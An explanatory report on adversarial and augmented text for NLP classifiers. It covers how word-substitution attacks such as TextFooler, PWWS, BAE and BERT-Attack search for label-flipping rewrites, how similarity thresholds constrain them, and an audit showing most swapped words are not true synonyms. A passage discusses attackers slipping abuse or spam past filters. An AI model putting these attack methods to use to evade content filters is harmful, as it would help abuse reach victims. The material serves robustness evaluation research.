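# Semantic fidelity and variation in adversarial and augmented text

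## Adversarial text, augmented text and what a rewrite must keep

Adversarial text and augmented text both come from programs that take a piece of writing and produce altered versions of it. Researchers use adversarial text to test a language system, altering an input so that the system makes an error even though the correct answer has not changed. They use augmented text to train a system, adding altered or newly generated labeled examples to the training data. In both cases, the rewrite must mean nearly the same thing as the original so that the original answer still applies, but it must also differ from the original to be useful.

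The usual setting is text classification, where a classifier assigns each document one class from a fixed list. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, give two typical cases, spam detection and sentiment analysis, which sorts reviews into positive and negative. The classifier learns from a training set of documents, each paired with a label, which is the class a person chose for it.

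Labelling by hand is slow, so researchers who use rewrites as adversarial or augmented text give each rewrite the label of its original. Semantic fidelity, the degree to which a rewrite means what the original means, usually makes this safe.

If a classifier correctly labels a review as positive but labels a program's rewrite of it as negative, the second label is an error only if the rewrite is still positive. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about machine translation. Without a requirement to preserve meaning, "he's very friendly" counts as an adversarial version of "he's very adversarial", and even a perfect translation of it counts as a failure. In training, a rewrite that turns a positive review negative but keeps the positive label gives the classifier a wrong example to learn from.

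Variation matters because a classifier that handles the original will usually handle a near copy too, so testing it on the copy reveals no errors, and training on the copy repeats what the data already held. Feng, Gangal and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Data Augmentation Approaches for NLP*, advise that augmented data be neither too similar to the original data nor too different. A model trained on data that is too similar may overfit, fitting its training examples closely but doing worse on new ones, while data that is too different is unlike anything in the model's domain. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) describes the usual case for generating training text with large language models as the belief that such models write more diverse text and that diversity makes better classifiers.

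A flipped photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, and a tiny change to every pixel is invisible. Text has no equivalent of these changes. A reader can generally see even one altered character, and as *Text Augmentation in a Multi-Task View* (2021) notes, a slight edit can change the meaning a great deal. Even replacing a word with a synonym can change the meaning. In *Embeddings*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) say that probably no two words mean exactly the same thing, citing a linguistic principle that any difference in form goes with some difference in meaning. For example, "H2O" and "water" name the same substance, but "H2O" would be odd in a hiking guide. If the principle holds, no change of wording can preserve meaning perfectly, so the practical question is how much difference a given task can tolerate.

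### One review, four rewrites

An invented review makes the distinctions easier to see.

| Version | Text | Original words kept | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The plot takes its time, and I would gladly watch this film again. | – | positive |
| Near copy | The plot takes its time, and I would gladly watch this movie again. | 12 of 13 | positive |
| Faithful paraphrase | I'd be happy to see this movie once more; the story is in no hurry. | 2 of 13 | positive |
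| Drifted version | The plot takes its time, and I would possibly watch this film again. | 12 of 13 | open to dispute |
| Opposite | The plot takes its time, and I would never watch this film again. | 12 of 13 | negative |

Surface variation is a difference in wording, spelling, layout or sentence structure. Meaning change is a difference in what the text says, and it is called drift when it is unintended. The table shows that surface variation is a poor predictor of meaning change. A program that counts shared words gives the opposite the same score as the near copy and gives the paraphrase the lowest score. Michel and colleagues propose a scale for human raters that runs from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (essentially equal and well formed). On that scale, the near copy and the paraphrase would both score about 5. The opposite would get a 1, the score for text on the same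 topic with a different meaning.

If the classifier labels the paraphrase "negative", it has made a mistake, but "negative" is the correct label for the opposite. The drifted version is harder to judge. Most readers would probably still call it positive if the only labels were positive and negative, but on a scale of one to five stars it has surely lost a star. Label preservation, meaning that the original's correct label is still correct for the rewrite, therefore depends on the set of labels as well as on the rewrite.

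Near copies are sometimes useful. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) opens with a one-line movie review in which changing "film" to "films" flips a classifier's prediction. Such a flip is a very clear failure, but any particular near copy is unlikely to cause one.

A rewrite can preserve a text's label without preserving its meaning, and the reverse. Kobayashi (2018), in *Contextual Augmentation*, starts from the positive sentence "the actors are fantastic". Replacing "actors" with "songs" changes the subject, but the sentence is still positive and makes a good training example. Replacing "fantastic" with "terrible" makes the label wrong. A language model that fills the gap from context alone may well produce "terrible", since the word fits, so Kobayashi gives the model the label along with the context. Morris and colleagues describe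 the reverse case, a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Adversarial and augmented text both need correct labels, and fidelity is a proxy for that. For sentiment and most other common tasks it is a good proxy, though somewhat stricter than necessary.

A program that augments data often makes ten rewrites of each text, so variety within the set also matters: ten paraphrases may all differ from the original but hardly differ from each other. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, separate variety of form from variety of content. They show two sets of replies to a question about what the asker missed in the first 20 minutes. The first set ranges from "Pretty much everything" to "Nothing, really", so it varies in both form and content.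 The second set, which includes "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful", varies only in form. Someone who wants faithful rewrites wants a set like the second, with many wordings of a single message.

### How an attack is put together

An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial text. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) is a software library that assembles 16 published attacks from four kinds of interchangeable parts. A transformation proposes changes, and a search method chooses which changes to try and in what order or combination. Constraints are tests that a candidate rewrite must pass. A goal function checks whether the model's output counts as a failure.

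*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) describes the steps of a word-substitution attack. The attack first lists possible substitutes for each word. For "gladly" in the review above, these might include "happily", "cheerfully", "possibly" and "never". It then ranks the words in the sentence, usually by how much each affects the classifier's output, and works through them in that order. After each swap, it discards the new sentence if it breaks any of the constraints. It stops once a sentence meets them all and the classifier mislabels it.

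The substitutes may come from a dictionary, from a table of words with similar numerical representations, or from a language model's guesses at a blanked-out word. Any of these sources can supply a word that changes the meaning. Chiang and Lee point out that WordNet, a large database of English word senses, lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", which is correct for the sense "push for something" but wrong for "I highly recommend it". If the attack ignores senses, only a constraint can keep that swap out of the final text.

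*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines the search space as all the rewrites that the transformation can produce and the constraints allow. Loosening a constraint enlarges this space, so an attack can succeed more often even if its search method hasn't improved. Comparing two attacks therefore requires knowing how strict each one's constraints were. The TextAttack library also uses transformations and constraints to make extra training examples, but without searching for a model error. A constraint that allows changes in meaning therefore damages both tests and training data.

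### The four constraints

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four kinds and illustrate each with a damaged version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

Semantics constraints require the rewrite to keep the original's meaning, so changing "a summer's day" to "a winter's day" violates them. Grammaticality constraints rule out new errors such as "Shall I compares thee". Overlap constraints limit how far the two texts may differ character by character. One common measure is edit distance, the minimum number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. A line that garbles "compare" and ends in "a 5umm3r's day" differs too much from the original, although a reader can still work it out. Non-suspicion constraints require the text to look unmodified.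 "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning, but "gonna" is obviously not Shakespeare's wording.

Few situations require all four fully. A student who wants a plagiarised essay to get past a checker needs correct grammar. People who share a pirated document know that someone has altered it and do not mind if they can still read it. What looks suspicious also depends on the setting, since a sentence that seems normal in a young child's homework may stand out in an academic paper.

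Overlap differs from the other three constraints because it directly limits surface variation. A strict overlap constraint would reject the faithful paraphrase of the film review, which satisfies the other three, and accept the opposite version, which fails only on semantics. Software can count characters, and rule-based checkers find many grammatical errors. Checking semantics requires comparing the meanings of two texts, and most attacks use embeddings to do this.

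### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or a longer text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The underlying idea, from linguists of the 1950s, is that words with similar meanings turn up in similar surroundings. The simplest embedding just counts those surroundings. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts, from Wikipedia, of how often three words occur near "computer", "data" and "pie":

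| | computer | data | pie |
|---|---|---|---|
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 5 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 5 |
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 442 |

Each row is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin to a point in space. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For "cherry" and "information" the top is 2 × 3325 + 8 × 3982 + 442 × 5 = 40,716. The lengths are about 442 and 5,188, so the cosine is about 0.018. For "digital" and "information" the cosine is 0.996 because the two arrows point almost the same way. The much larger counts for "information" don't lower it, since dividing by the lengths removes the effect of frequency.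 In general the cosine runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for right angles, to 1 for the same direction. Raw counts are never negative, so here it cannot fall below 0.

Modern embeddings are shorter lists, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers, that a program learns from text. The individual numbers have no interpretation. A sentence encoder produces one list for a whole sentence. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) introduced a widely known encoder by modifying BERT, a language model that previously had to process two sentences together to compare them. Ten thousand sentences make about 50 million pairs, so encoding each sentence once and then comparing the lists takes much less computation.

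The constraint in an attack is a minimum cosine similarity, called the threshold. Chiang and Lee describe one version that compares the embeddings of the old and new words, and another that compares the embeddings of the sentence before and after the swap. For the sentence version, though, many attacks encode only a window around the changed word, in some cases seven words on either side.

Words that fit the same contexts tend to get similar embeddings, even when their meanings differ. For example, "gladly", "possibly" and "never" all fit in "I would ___ watch this film again". Some attacks use word embeddings adjusted by counter-fitting, which pulls synonyms closer together and pushes opposites apart. How well cosine scores agree with human readers depends on the encoder and the threshold, and has to be tested.

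### Other tests, and how to count successes

Two other tests of meaning don't use a similarity score. The first, bidirectional entailment, counts two texts as equivalent if each follows from the other. "I would gladly watch this film again" follows from the original review, but the review does not follow from that sentence, which omits the remark about the plot. The omission would go undetected if researchers checked only whether the rewrite follows from the original. The second test uses a judge model, a language model that researchers ask whether two texts mean the same thing.

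A valid example is an adversarial text that meets its fidelity requirement, as judged by people or by a stated test. Suppose an attack runs on 50 reviews and finds rewrites that fool the classifier for 40 of them, and readers accept 12 of those 40 as faithful. The attack success rate, the share of inputs for which the attack finds a rewrite that makes the model err, is 80%. The valid success rate also requires the rewrite to be valid, so it is 12 out of 50, or 24%. Authors sometimes report the share of successful rewrites that are valid, which here is 12 out of 40, or 30%. That figure does not measure how often the attack succeeds, so readers need to check which denominator was used.

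## What formal definitions imply about the trade-off

An attack with a similarity threshold solves a constrained optimisation problem. Let x be the original text, y its correct label, x′ a rewrite, f the model under attack and s(x, x′) the similarity score. The attack tries to

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all rewrites x′ with s(x, x′) ≥ τ

Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label, and τ (tau) is the threshold. The form comes from research on images, where the limit applies to how much the pixel values change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found it in nearly every paper they surveyed on defending models against small changes. For text, Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, requires that the classifier give the rewrite a different label from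 the original and that the score reach the threshold. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) expresses the same rule as a maximum distance, using distance as a proxy for what readers notice, which is hard to measure in text.

Raising the threshold τ can only remove allowed rewrites. Every text that scores at least 0.95 also scores at least 0.80, so the set of rewrites allowed at 0.95 lies inside the set allowed at 0.80. If an exhaustive search of the larger set finds no error, the smaller set has none either. Under exhaustive search, the attack success rate therefore cannot increase as the threshold rises. This is true of any score, including one unrelated to meaning, so a lower success rate at a higher threshold is no evidence that the threshold protects meaning.

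Real attacks cannot search exhaustively, because a 20-word sentence with ten substitutes for each word has more than 10^20 rewrites. They use shortcuts, which can work better under a stricter similarity threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a greedy search always makes the most damaging swap allowed. At a threshold of 0.80, its first swap cuts the classifier's confidence from 0.95 to 0.60 and lowers the similarity to 0.82. Any second swap would bring the similarity below the threshold, so the attack fails. At a threshold of 0.90, that first swap is not allowed. The search makes two milder swaps, which together lower confidence to 0.45 at a similarity of 0.92, and the label flips. Gilmer and colleagues use the term hardness inversion for this kind of result, where a model seems more robust against an attacker who has more options. They take it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation,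 for example a search that got stuck.

Under the same constraints, Morris and colleagues found adversarial text for 10.6% of 1,000 movie-review sentences with a greedy search and 12.0% with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines a population of candidates. The genetic algorithm needed about 4,400 queries to the classifier, and the greedy search needed 27. Because a search can miss adversarial text that meets the constraints, any reported success rate is a lower bound on what the constraints allow.

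### Valid success at different thresholds

Suppose someone runs an attack on 100 reviews at three thresholds, and readers check every rewrite that fools the classifier. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Threshold | Reviews with a fooling rewrite | Rewrites that readers accept | Attack success rate | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 30 | 24 | 30% | 24% |
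| 0.99 | 8 | 8 | 8% | 8% |

Moving from 0.80 to 0.95 lowers attack success by 50 points and raises valid success by 4 points. At 0.99, every success is valid, but the attack misses most of the errors it could have exposed.

Valid success can rise while the set of allowed rewrites shrinks because most attacks stop at the first rewrite that fools the classifier. At a threshold of 0.80, that rewrite is often unfaithful, even if a faithful one later in the list would also have worked. An exhaustive search with a reader checking every candidate would find at least as many valid examples at 0.80 as at 0.95.

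Even when nearly all the candidates that pass the score's threshold keep the meaning, most of an attack's counted successes can be false. Suppose 1,000 candidates pass, of which 950 keep the meaning and 50 change the correct label. A good classifier might change its answer on 2% of the faithful candidates, which gives 19 real errors. It might also correctly change its answer on 80% of the other 50. The attack counts those 40 as successes, so 40 of its 59 successes are false. The false share is higher with a better classifier. If it errs on only 0.2% of the faithful candidates, about 2 successes are real and 40 are false. A threshold that works for a weak classifier may therefore be much too loose for a strong one.

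Morris calls these false successes second-order adversarial examples, because the text has fooled the similarity model and not necessarily the classifier. In one example, a classifier must decide whether "Two men are sitting down" follows from a sentence about two bearded men sitting side by side. The rewrite is "Two women are standing down". The classifier correctly changes its answer from "follows" to "contradicts", but the sentence encoder gives the two versions a similarity of 0.93, so an attack with a threshold of 0.90 would report an error. Similarity scores use different scales, so a threshold that suits one may be useless for another. Morris therefore compares them by plotting real errors against false ones as the threshold changes. A good score lets through many real errors before it lets through many false ones.

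The best threshold depends on the score. With a perfect score, it would sit exactly where meaning starts to change, and a stricter threshold would only reject faithful rewrites. If the score had no relation to meaning, raising the threshold would discard faithful and unfaithful rewrites at the same rate, so the loosest setting would give the most valid successes. Actual scores are somewhere in between, which accounts for part of the apparent trade-off. If an encoder gives the faithful paraphrase of the film review a score of 0.85 and the opposite version 0.93, any threshold that excludes the opposite also excludes the paraphrase. A better score would recover that lost variation, but some trade-off would remain because a decent model makes fewer errors on faithful text than on arbitrary text.

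Researchers still sometimes read similarity scores as if their scale were fixed. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) tests programs that translate mathematical statements into the language of a proof checker, and takes cosine similarities of 64–72% as a sign that the paraphrases largely kept their meaning. These figures are not directly comparable with those in Morris's example, which uses a different encoder, but such scores mean little until we know what unfaithful paraphrases score, such as those that change a theorem by swapping "some" for "all".

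Two other definitions drop the similarity threshold. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) tests equivalence by bidirectional entailment and looks for equivalent pairs with the lowest possible similarity score. This reverses the usual problem by holding meaning fixed and maximizing variation. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) uses a separate, fixed language model as an observer and defines meaning as preserved when the features a text activates in that model don't change.

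### Preserved meaning and preserved labels

The constraint is about meaning, but the loss is about the label, so the definition goes wrong wherever the two come apart.

If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, an attack with a flawless fidelity constraint could still replace "why" with "wherefore" and report the classifier's correct new answer as an error. A strict fidelity constraint would also reject changing "I loved every minute of *Casablanca*" to "I loved every minute of *Vertigo*", because the new sentence is about a different film. Both sentences are positive, so a sentiment classifier that changes its answer has made a mistake that the constraint would hide.

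The rules in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) are closer to preserving labels than the word "equivalent" suggests. One rule changes "is" to "was" in movie reviews, as in "Ray Charles was legendary". This changes the tense but not the sentiment, and it flipped 4% of a classifier's correct predictions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin also point out that adding a word may have no semantic impact "for the task at hand". Nie (2019), in *Reading Group Blog*, reports an objection from a discussion of the paper that two sentences can have the same effect in a task without being synonymous. The objection is right about language, but the flipped predictions are still errors. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) avoids the problem by defining adversarial examples as label-preserving modifications.

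Fidelity is a popular constraint mostly because one similarity score can serve every task, whereas a check on labels has to be rebuilt for each set of labels. Neither constraint can expose a model that gives the same answer after a change in meaning that calls for a different one.

### Comparing the damage to input and output

In translation, meaning and correct output almost always change together, because a translation has to carry over whatever the input says. Michel and colleagues use this to define success for translation and other text-to-text models. Let r be a human reference translation, t the model's translation of the original, and t′ its translation of the rewrite. The relative damage to the output is

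d = (s(r, t) − s(r, t′)) / s(r, t)

or 0 if the new translation is at least as close to the reference as the old one. The attack succeeds if

s(x, x′) + d > 1

which is the same as d > 1 − s(x, x′). In words, the output has lost more of its meaning than the input did. Dividing by s(r, t) makes results comparable between languages that models translate well and languages that they translate badly.

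The rule deals properly with the case of "he's very adversarial" and "he's very friendly". Say the two inputs have a similarity of 0.2, and the model translates the new sentence perfectly. Its output now differs from the old reference, and the similarity there drops from 0.60 to 0.12, so d is 0.8. The sum is exactly 1, and the attack has shown nothing. (These numbers are invented too.)

Michel and colleagues give two real examples, scored with chrF, which counts shared runs of characters. In the first, typos in three words of a French sentence about lawsuits gave an input similarity of 0.81. The English output was reduced to a fragment, for a damage score d of 0.84. The sum is 1.65, so the attack clearly succeeded. In the second, typos in two words of the short sentence "C'était en Juillet 1969" gave an input similarity of 0.54 and a d of 0, so by this rule the attack failed. However, anyone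 who knows French can read the misspelled sentence, and the translation lost the month, changing from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". A human rater would probably have called that a success. The formula is sound, but it can misjudge an attack when the scores put into it are wrong.

Counting damage to the input can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Against one French-to-English model, unconstrained word replacement damaged the output slightly more than swapping letters inside words (0.26 against 0.24), but it damaged the input far more. When the meaning preserved in the input is added to the damage to the output, letter swaps score higher (1.10 against 0.999).

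The rule sets no minimum for fidelity. An attack that destroys half of the input's meaning and 60% of the output's has a sum of 1.1 and passes, which is a good reason to follow Michel and colleagues' advice and report both parts. They also suggest adapting the rule to classification by scoring the output as right or wrong. Then d is 1 whenever the label flips, and any similarity above zero brings the sum above 1, so the cutoff has to be higher. Requiring a sum of at least 1.9 is equivalent to requiring a flipped label and a similarity of at least 0.9, as the threshold rule does.

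*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) mentions later work that adapted the framework to semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into formal queries or commands, and other work that used the framework's metrics as rewards to train a generator of adversarial text. Gilmer and colleagues relate adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, by which a metric stops being useful once it becomes a target. The second use is riskier because a generator trained on a similarity score will tend to produce rewrites that score well, whether or not they keep the original meaning.

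### Normalised paraphrase probability

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a score that also penalises unnatural sentences, which similarity between embeddings does not explicitly do. They translate a sentence into Portuguese and French and back into English, and use the translation models' probabilities to get P(x′|x), the probability of producing the paraphrase x′ from x. Their semantic score is

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

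The division is needed because raw probabilities are not comparable between sentences. Suppose one sentence has ten perfect paraphrases. They share the probability with the original, so each of the eleven might get 0.05. Another sentence has no good paraphrase, so the models return the original with probability 0.60 and a clumsy version with 0.06. The clumsy version has a higher raw probability than the perfect paraphrases. Dividing by the probability of the original gives each perfect paraphrase a score of 1 and the clumsy one 0.1. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) adds that longer sentences always have lower probabilities, which the division also corrects for.

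Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers which paraphrases were equivalent and chose the threshold that best separated the answers, 0.0008. A paraphrase can therefore be 1,250 times less probable than the original and still pass. Because probability ratios and cosine similarities measure different things, this threshold is not necessarily laxer than a cosine threshold of 0.9, and only human judgements can show how strict either one is.

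Their experiments also give a rough idea of how much selecting by score reduces the share of valid examples. On questions about images, readers judged the top-scoring adversarial text equivalent to the original in 36% of 300 comparisons, compared with 45% when people picked from the system's candidates instead. For movie reviews, the figure rose from 26% to 33%. The paraphrase generator and the models under attack were the same, so the difference comes from valid examples that the system had already found but ranked too low.

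### What attackers need to preserve

Gilmer and colleagues question whether security research should assume, as this report has so far, that a rewrite should stay close to an original. They list five rules an attacker might face and look for a realistic case of each.

| Rule for the attacker | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| No one can tell the input from the original | They found no compelling case |
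| The content of a given original must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must look or sound ordinary | A voicemail or advertisement that secretly commands a voice assistant |
| The input must carry some content of a certain kind | Spam that delivers an advertisement |
| No restriction | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

An attacker may prefer a subtle change but will use an obvious one if it works. People who watch a pirated boxing match tolerate odd cropping, for example, and a spammer has no original message to stay close to.

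In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) apply the argument to text. They consider similarity thresholds unnecessary because someone sending abuse wants it to get past the filter and be understood by the victim. They still rank preserving the "adversarial meaning" as a first priority, level with fooling the detector, and put small changes and good writing second. The meaning that must survive depends on the task. In an abusive message it is the insult, and in a fake review it is the false claim. Attacks designed to be imperceptible can score poorly by this standard. Human raters gave BERT-Attack, which enforces a sentence-similarity threshold, 0.45 out of 2 on fake reviews and 0.35 on abusive messages.

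For attacks on filters I find no good answer to this argument, and it would be strange to demand a cosine of 0.95 from a spammer. <br>

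## Inspections of attacks that substitute words

Researchers who build word-substitution attacks usually claim to preserve the original text's meaning by replacing words only with synonyms. Chiang and Lee checked this claim in a 2022 paper on synonym attacks, revised in 2023, by examining the replacement words. They found that few were synonyms in the sense the sentence required.

### TextFooler step by step

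*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that later papers on word substitution use as a baseline. TextFooler submits texts to the classifier and uses only the predicted label and confidence, so it needs no access to the classifier's internals.

The attack first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the attack adds the rise in confidence in the new label. As an invented example, suppose a classifier is 0.95 confident that the film review from the first section is positive, and deleting "gladly" lowers this to 0.40. Confidence in "positive" falls by 0.55 and confidence in "negative" rises by 0.55, so "gladly" gets an importance of 1.10. The attack skips very common words such as "the" and "none", since replacing them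 tends to break the grammar.

The attack depends heavily on ranking words by their importance to the classifier. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, the accuracy of a BERT classifier on one-sentence movie reviews fell to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking. The ranking can also reduce fidelity, because the words that matter most to a good classifier are often the ones that determine the label, and a slightly wrong synonym does the most harm there.

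For the top-ranked word, the attack selects up to 50 candidate replacements from a table of embeddings. These are the nearest words whose cosine similarity to the original word is at least 0.7. It discards candidates with a different part of speech, then puts each remaining one into the sentence and discards those that bring the similarity to the original sentence below a threshold. It measures sentence similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which most of the attacks in this section use.

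If any candidates that pass the filters flip the label, the attack picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word. Similarity therefore decides the choice among these candidates only at the last swap.

When Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler without the sentence filter, accuracy on the movie reviews fell further, from 11.5% to 6.2%, and average similarity to the originals fell from 0.65 to 0.58. In a review that calls some animated faces "very expressive", the attack changed the phrase to the absurd "very diction" without the filter. With the filter, it produced "very affective", which is less absurd but still wrong.

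They list other errors themselves. In "One man shows the ransom money to the other", the attack replaced "shows" with "testify", which is close to "shows" only in the sense of giving evidence. Changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" would be harmless in a movie review, but in a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it makes the original answer wrong if the first sentence mentions only a kid.

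### Four sources of candidates

The first source of substitutes is WordNet, which gives a separate set of synonyms for each sense of a word. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses it in an attack known as PWWS, which pools the synonyms of all a word's senses. Chiang and Lee list no constraint on meaning or grammar for PWWS, so whether a substitution preserves either depends on the candidates.

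TextFooler takes its candidate substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, which keep opposites apart. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) introduced counter-fitting as a way to adjust existing embeddings with little compute, and reported large improvements in judging whether two words are similar. But each word still has only one embedding, however many senses it has, so its list of neighbours is the same in every sentence.

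A masked language model takes the sentence into account because it predicts words from their surroundings. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) blanks out the chosen word and uses BERT to fill the gap. The results are usually more fluent than TextFooler's. For "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", and BAE produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". But a word that fits the sentence can reverse its meaning, as in Kobayashi's example of "fantastic" and "terrible". BERT may well fill the gap in "the food was good" with "bad". BAE therefore keeps only candidates with the same part of speech and a sentence similarity of at least 0.8.

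CLARE, the attack in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), also fills gaps, but it can create them in three ways. It can blank out a word, add a gap after a word, or blank out two neighbouring words and fill the space with one. The rewrite may therefore be longer or shorter than the original, which word-for-word swaps do not allow.

In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) leave the original word in place when they look for substitutes. They feed BERT the whole sentence and take its most probable predictions at that word's position, a method called reconstruction. They do this because once "cat" is blanked out of "I like the cat", nothing left in the sentence makes "cat" a better prediction than "dog". Reconstruction also takes less compute, because one pass through the model gives candidates for every position. It still does not separate synonyms from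 opposites, so for sentiment tasks Li and colleagues remove opposites with a dictionary.

Chiang and Lee attribute gap filling to BERT-Attack and reconstruction to BAE, but the two attacks' papers describe the reverse. This does not affect their counts for the two methods, since they generated the candidate lists themselves.

### What Chiang and Lee found among the swapped words

The audit uses attacks that other researchers had already run against a BERT classifier on AG News, a collection of news items in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. PWWS had an attack success rate of 57.25% and produced 4,140 adversarial texts, with 26,600 swapped words in total. For each original word, Chiang and Lee used software to pick the WordNet sense that fits the sentence, then checked whether the new word was a synonym in that sense.

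In the PWWS attack on one classifier, 5,398 of the substitutes, or 20.2%, were synonyms of the original word in the sense it had in the text. Another 20,055, or 75.4%, were synonyms of some other sense. About 3.8% were different forms of the original word, such as a noun made from a verb. A recount in the paper's appendix adds a category for everything else and puts 16.2% in the right sense and 73.2% in another sense. For PWWS attacks on three other classifiers, between 15.7% and 16.8% of substitutes had the right sense.

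The earlier example, "I highly recommend it", shows how this happens. In WordNet, the sense that fits the review lists only one other word, "commend", while the wrong sense lists "urge" and "advocate". PWWS pools these into three candidates and does not favour "commend", the only one that fits the review. If "urge" lowers the classifier's confidence most, PWWS selects it and the sentence becomes "I highly urge it".

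Real outputs are often worse. In a news item about a scientist analysing a politician's blood, PWWS changed "blood" to "lineage". It also changed the headline "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". Nearly every new word there is a synonym of the old one in some other context.

These shares are per word, and a PWWS text contains about six swaps on average. If each swap independently had a one-in-five chance of being right, all six would be right in about one text in 16,000. This calculation shows how quickly a poor source of candidates can make a whole text invalid, but it doesn't estimate how many texts are valid, because real swaps are not independent and readers tolerate some wrong ones.

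For the other three sources, Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had changed in the same news items and generated 30 candidates for each. The table gives the average number of candidates of each type.

| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted neighbours | Filling a gap | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
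| Opposite | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Other form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

Reconstruction does better than gap filling, as Li and colleagues expected, but it still offers one synonym with the right sense for about every seven words attacked. Counter-fitting removed all the opposites but few of the unrelated words. In a headline about a "Private Team" that "Sets Launch Date", the neighbours of "team" include "squad" but also "appliance" and "computers", and those of "sets" include "gambling" and "toys". BERT's suggestions for a blanked-out "private" include "google" and "baltimore".

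TextFooler's filters and its search for damaging words together barely changed the mix of word types among the candidates. In its finished texts for the same classifier, only 0.8% of the swapped words were right-sense synonyms, 3.3% were synonyms in another sense, 5.0% were other forms of the same word, and 90.9% were none of these. For the candidates, the neighbour column in the table works out at 0.7%, 3.4%, 5.2% and 90.7%. The filters may have removed some bad candidates while the search favoured others.

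BAE's finished texts had a similar make-up, with 0.9% right-sense synonyms and 89.4% in the last category. TextFooler's share of right-sense synonyms was 0.9% on one collection of movie reviews and 1.4% on another.

Some of these swaps still expose real errors. TextFooler changed a report on arthritis patients in Singapore into one on "bursitis patients in Malaysia". The new story is different and false, but its topic is the same, so a topic classifier that changes its answer is wrong. The audit measures whether the attacks replace words with actual synonyms, so its results don't show how many of the original labels are still correct.

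### Tests of the filters

Chiang and Lee next tested the filters one at a time, starting with word similarity. For each attacked word, they used counter-fitted embeddings to compute its cosine similarity to right-sense synonyms and to one type of bad replacement. They then asked how well a threshold could separate the two groups.

Their measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. Precision is the share of words the filter accepts that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the filter accepts. In this test, a perfect filter has an area of 1 and a random one has 0.5.

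| Right-sense synonyms against | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter is excellent at catching opposites, as expected, because its embeddings were built to separate them. It is only slightly better than chance at catching wrong-sense synonyms, the main fault in PWWS. No threshold could make it good at this, because the cosine similarity between "urge" and "recommend" is the same in a film review as in a travel warning.

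The sentence filter could in principle use the context. To test the filter, Chiang and Lee swapped one to ten words in each news item, using a single type of replacement, and measured similarity to the original within a window of seven words on either side of the latest swap. Similarity fell by about the same amount for right-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms and opposites. Even with random common words it stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while attacks often set their thresholds at around 0.85 or lower. The scores for different types also overlap so heavily that no threshold can sort individual sentences by type of replacement.

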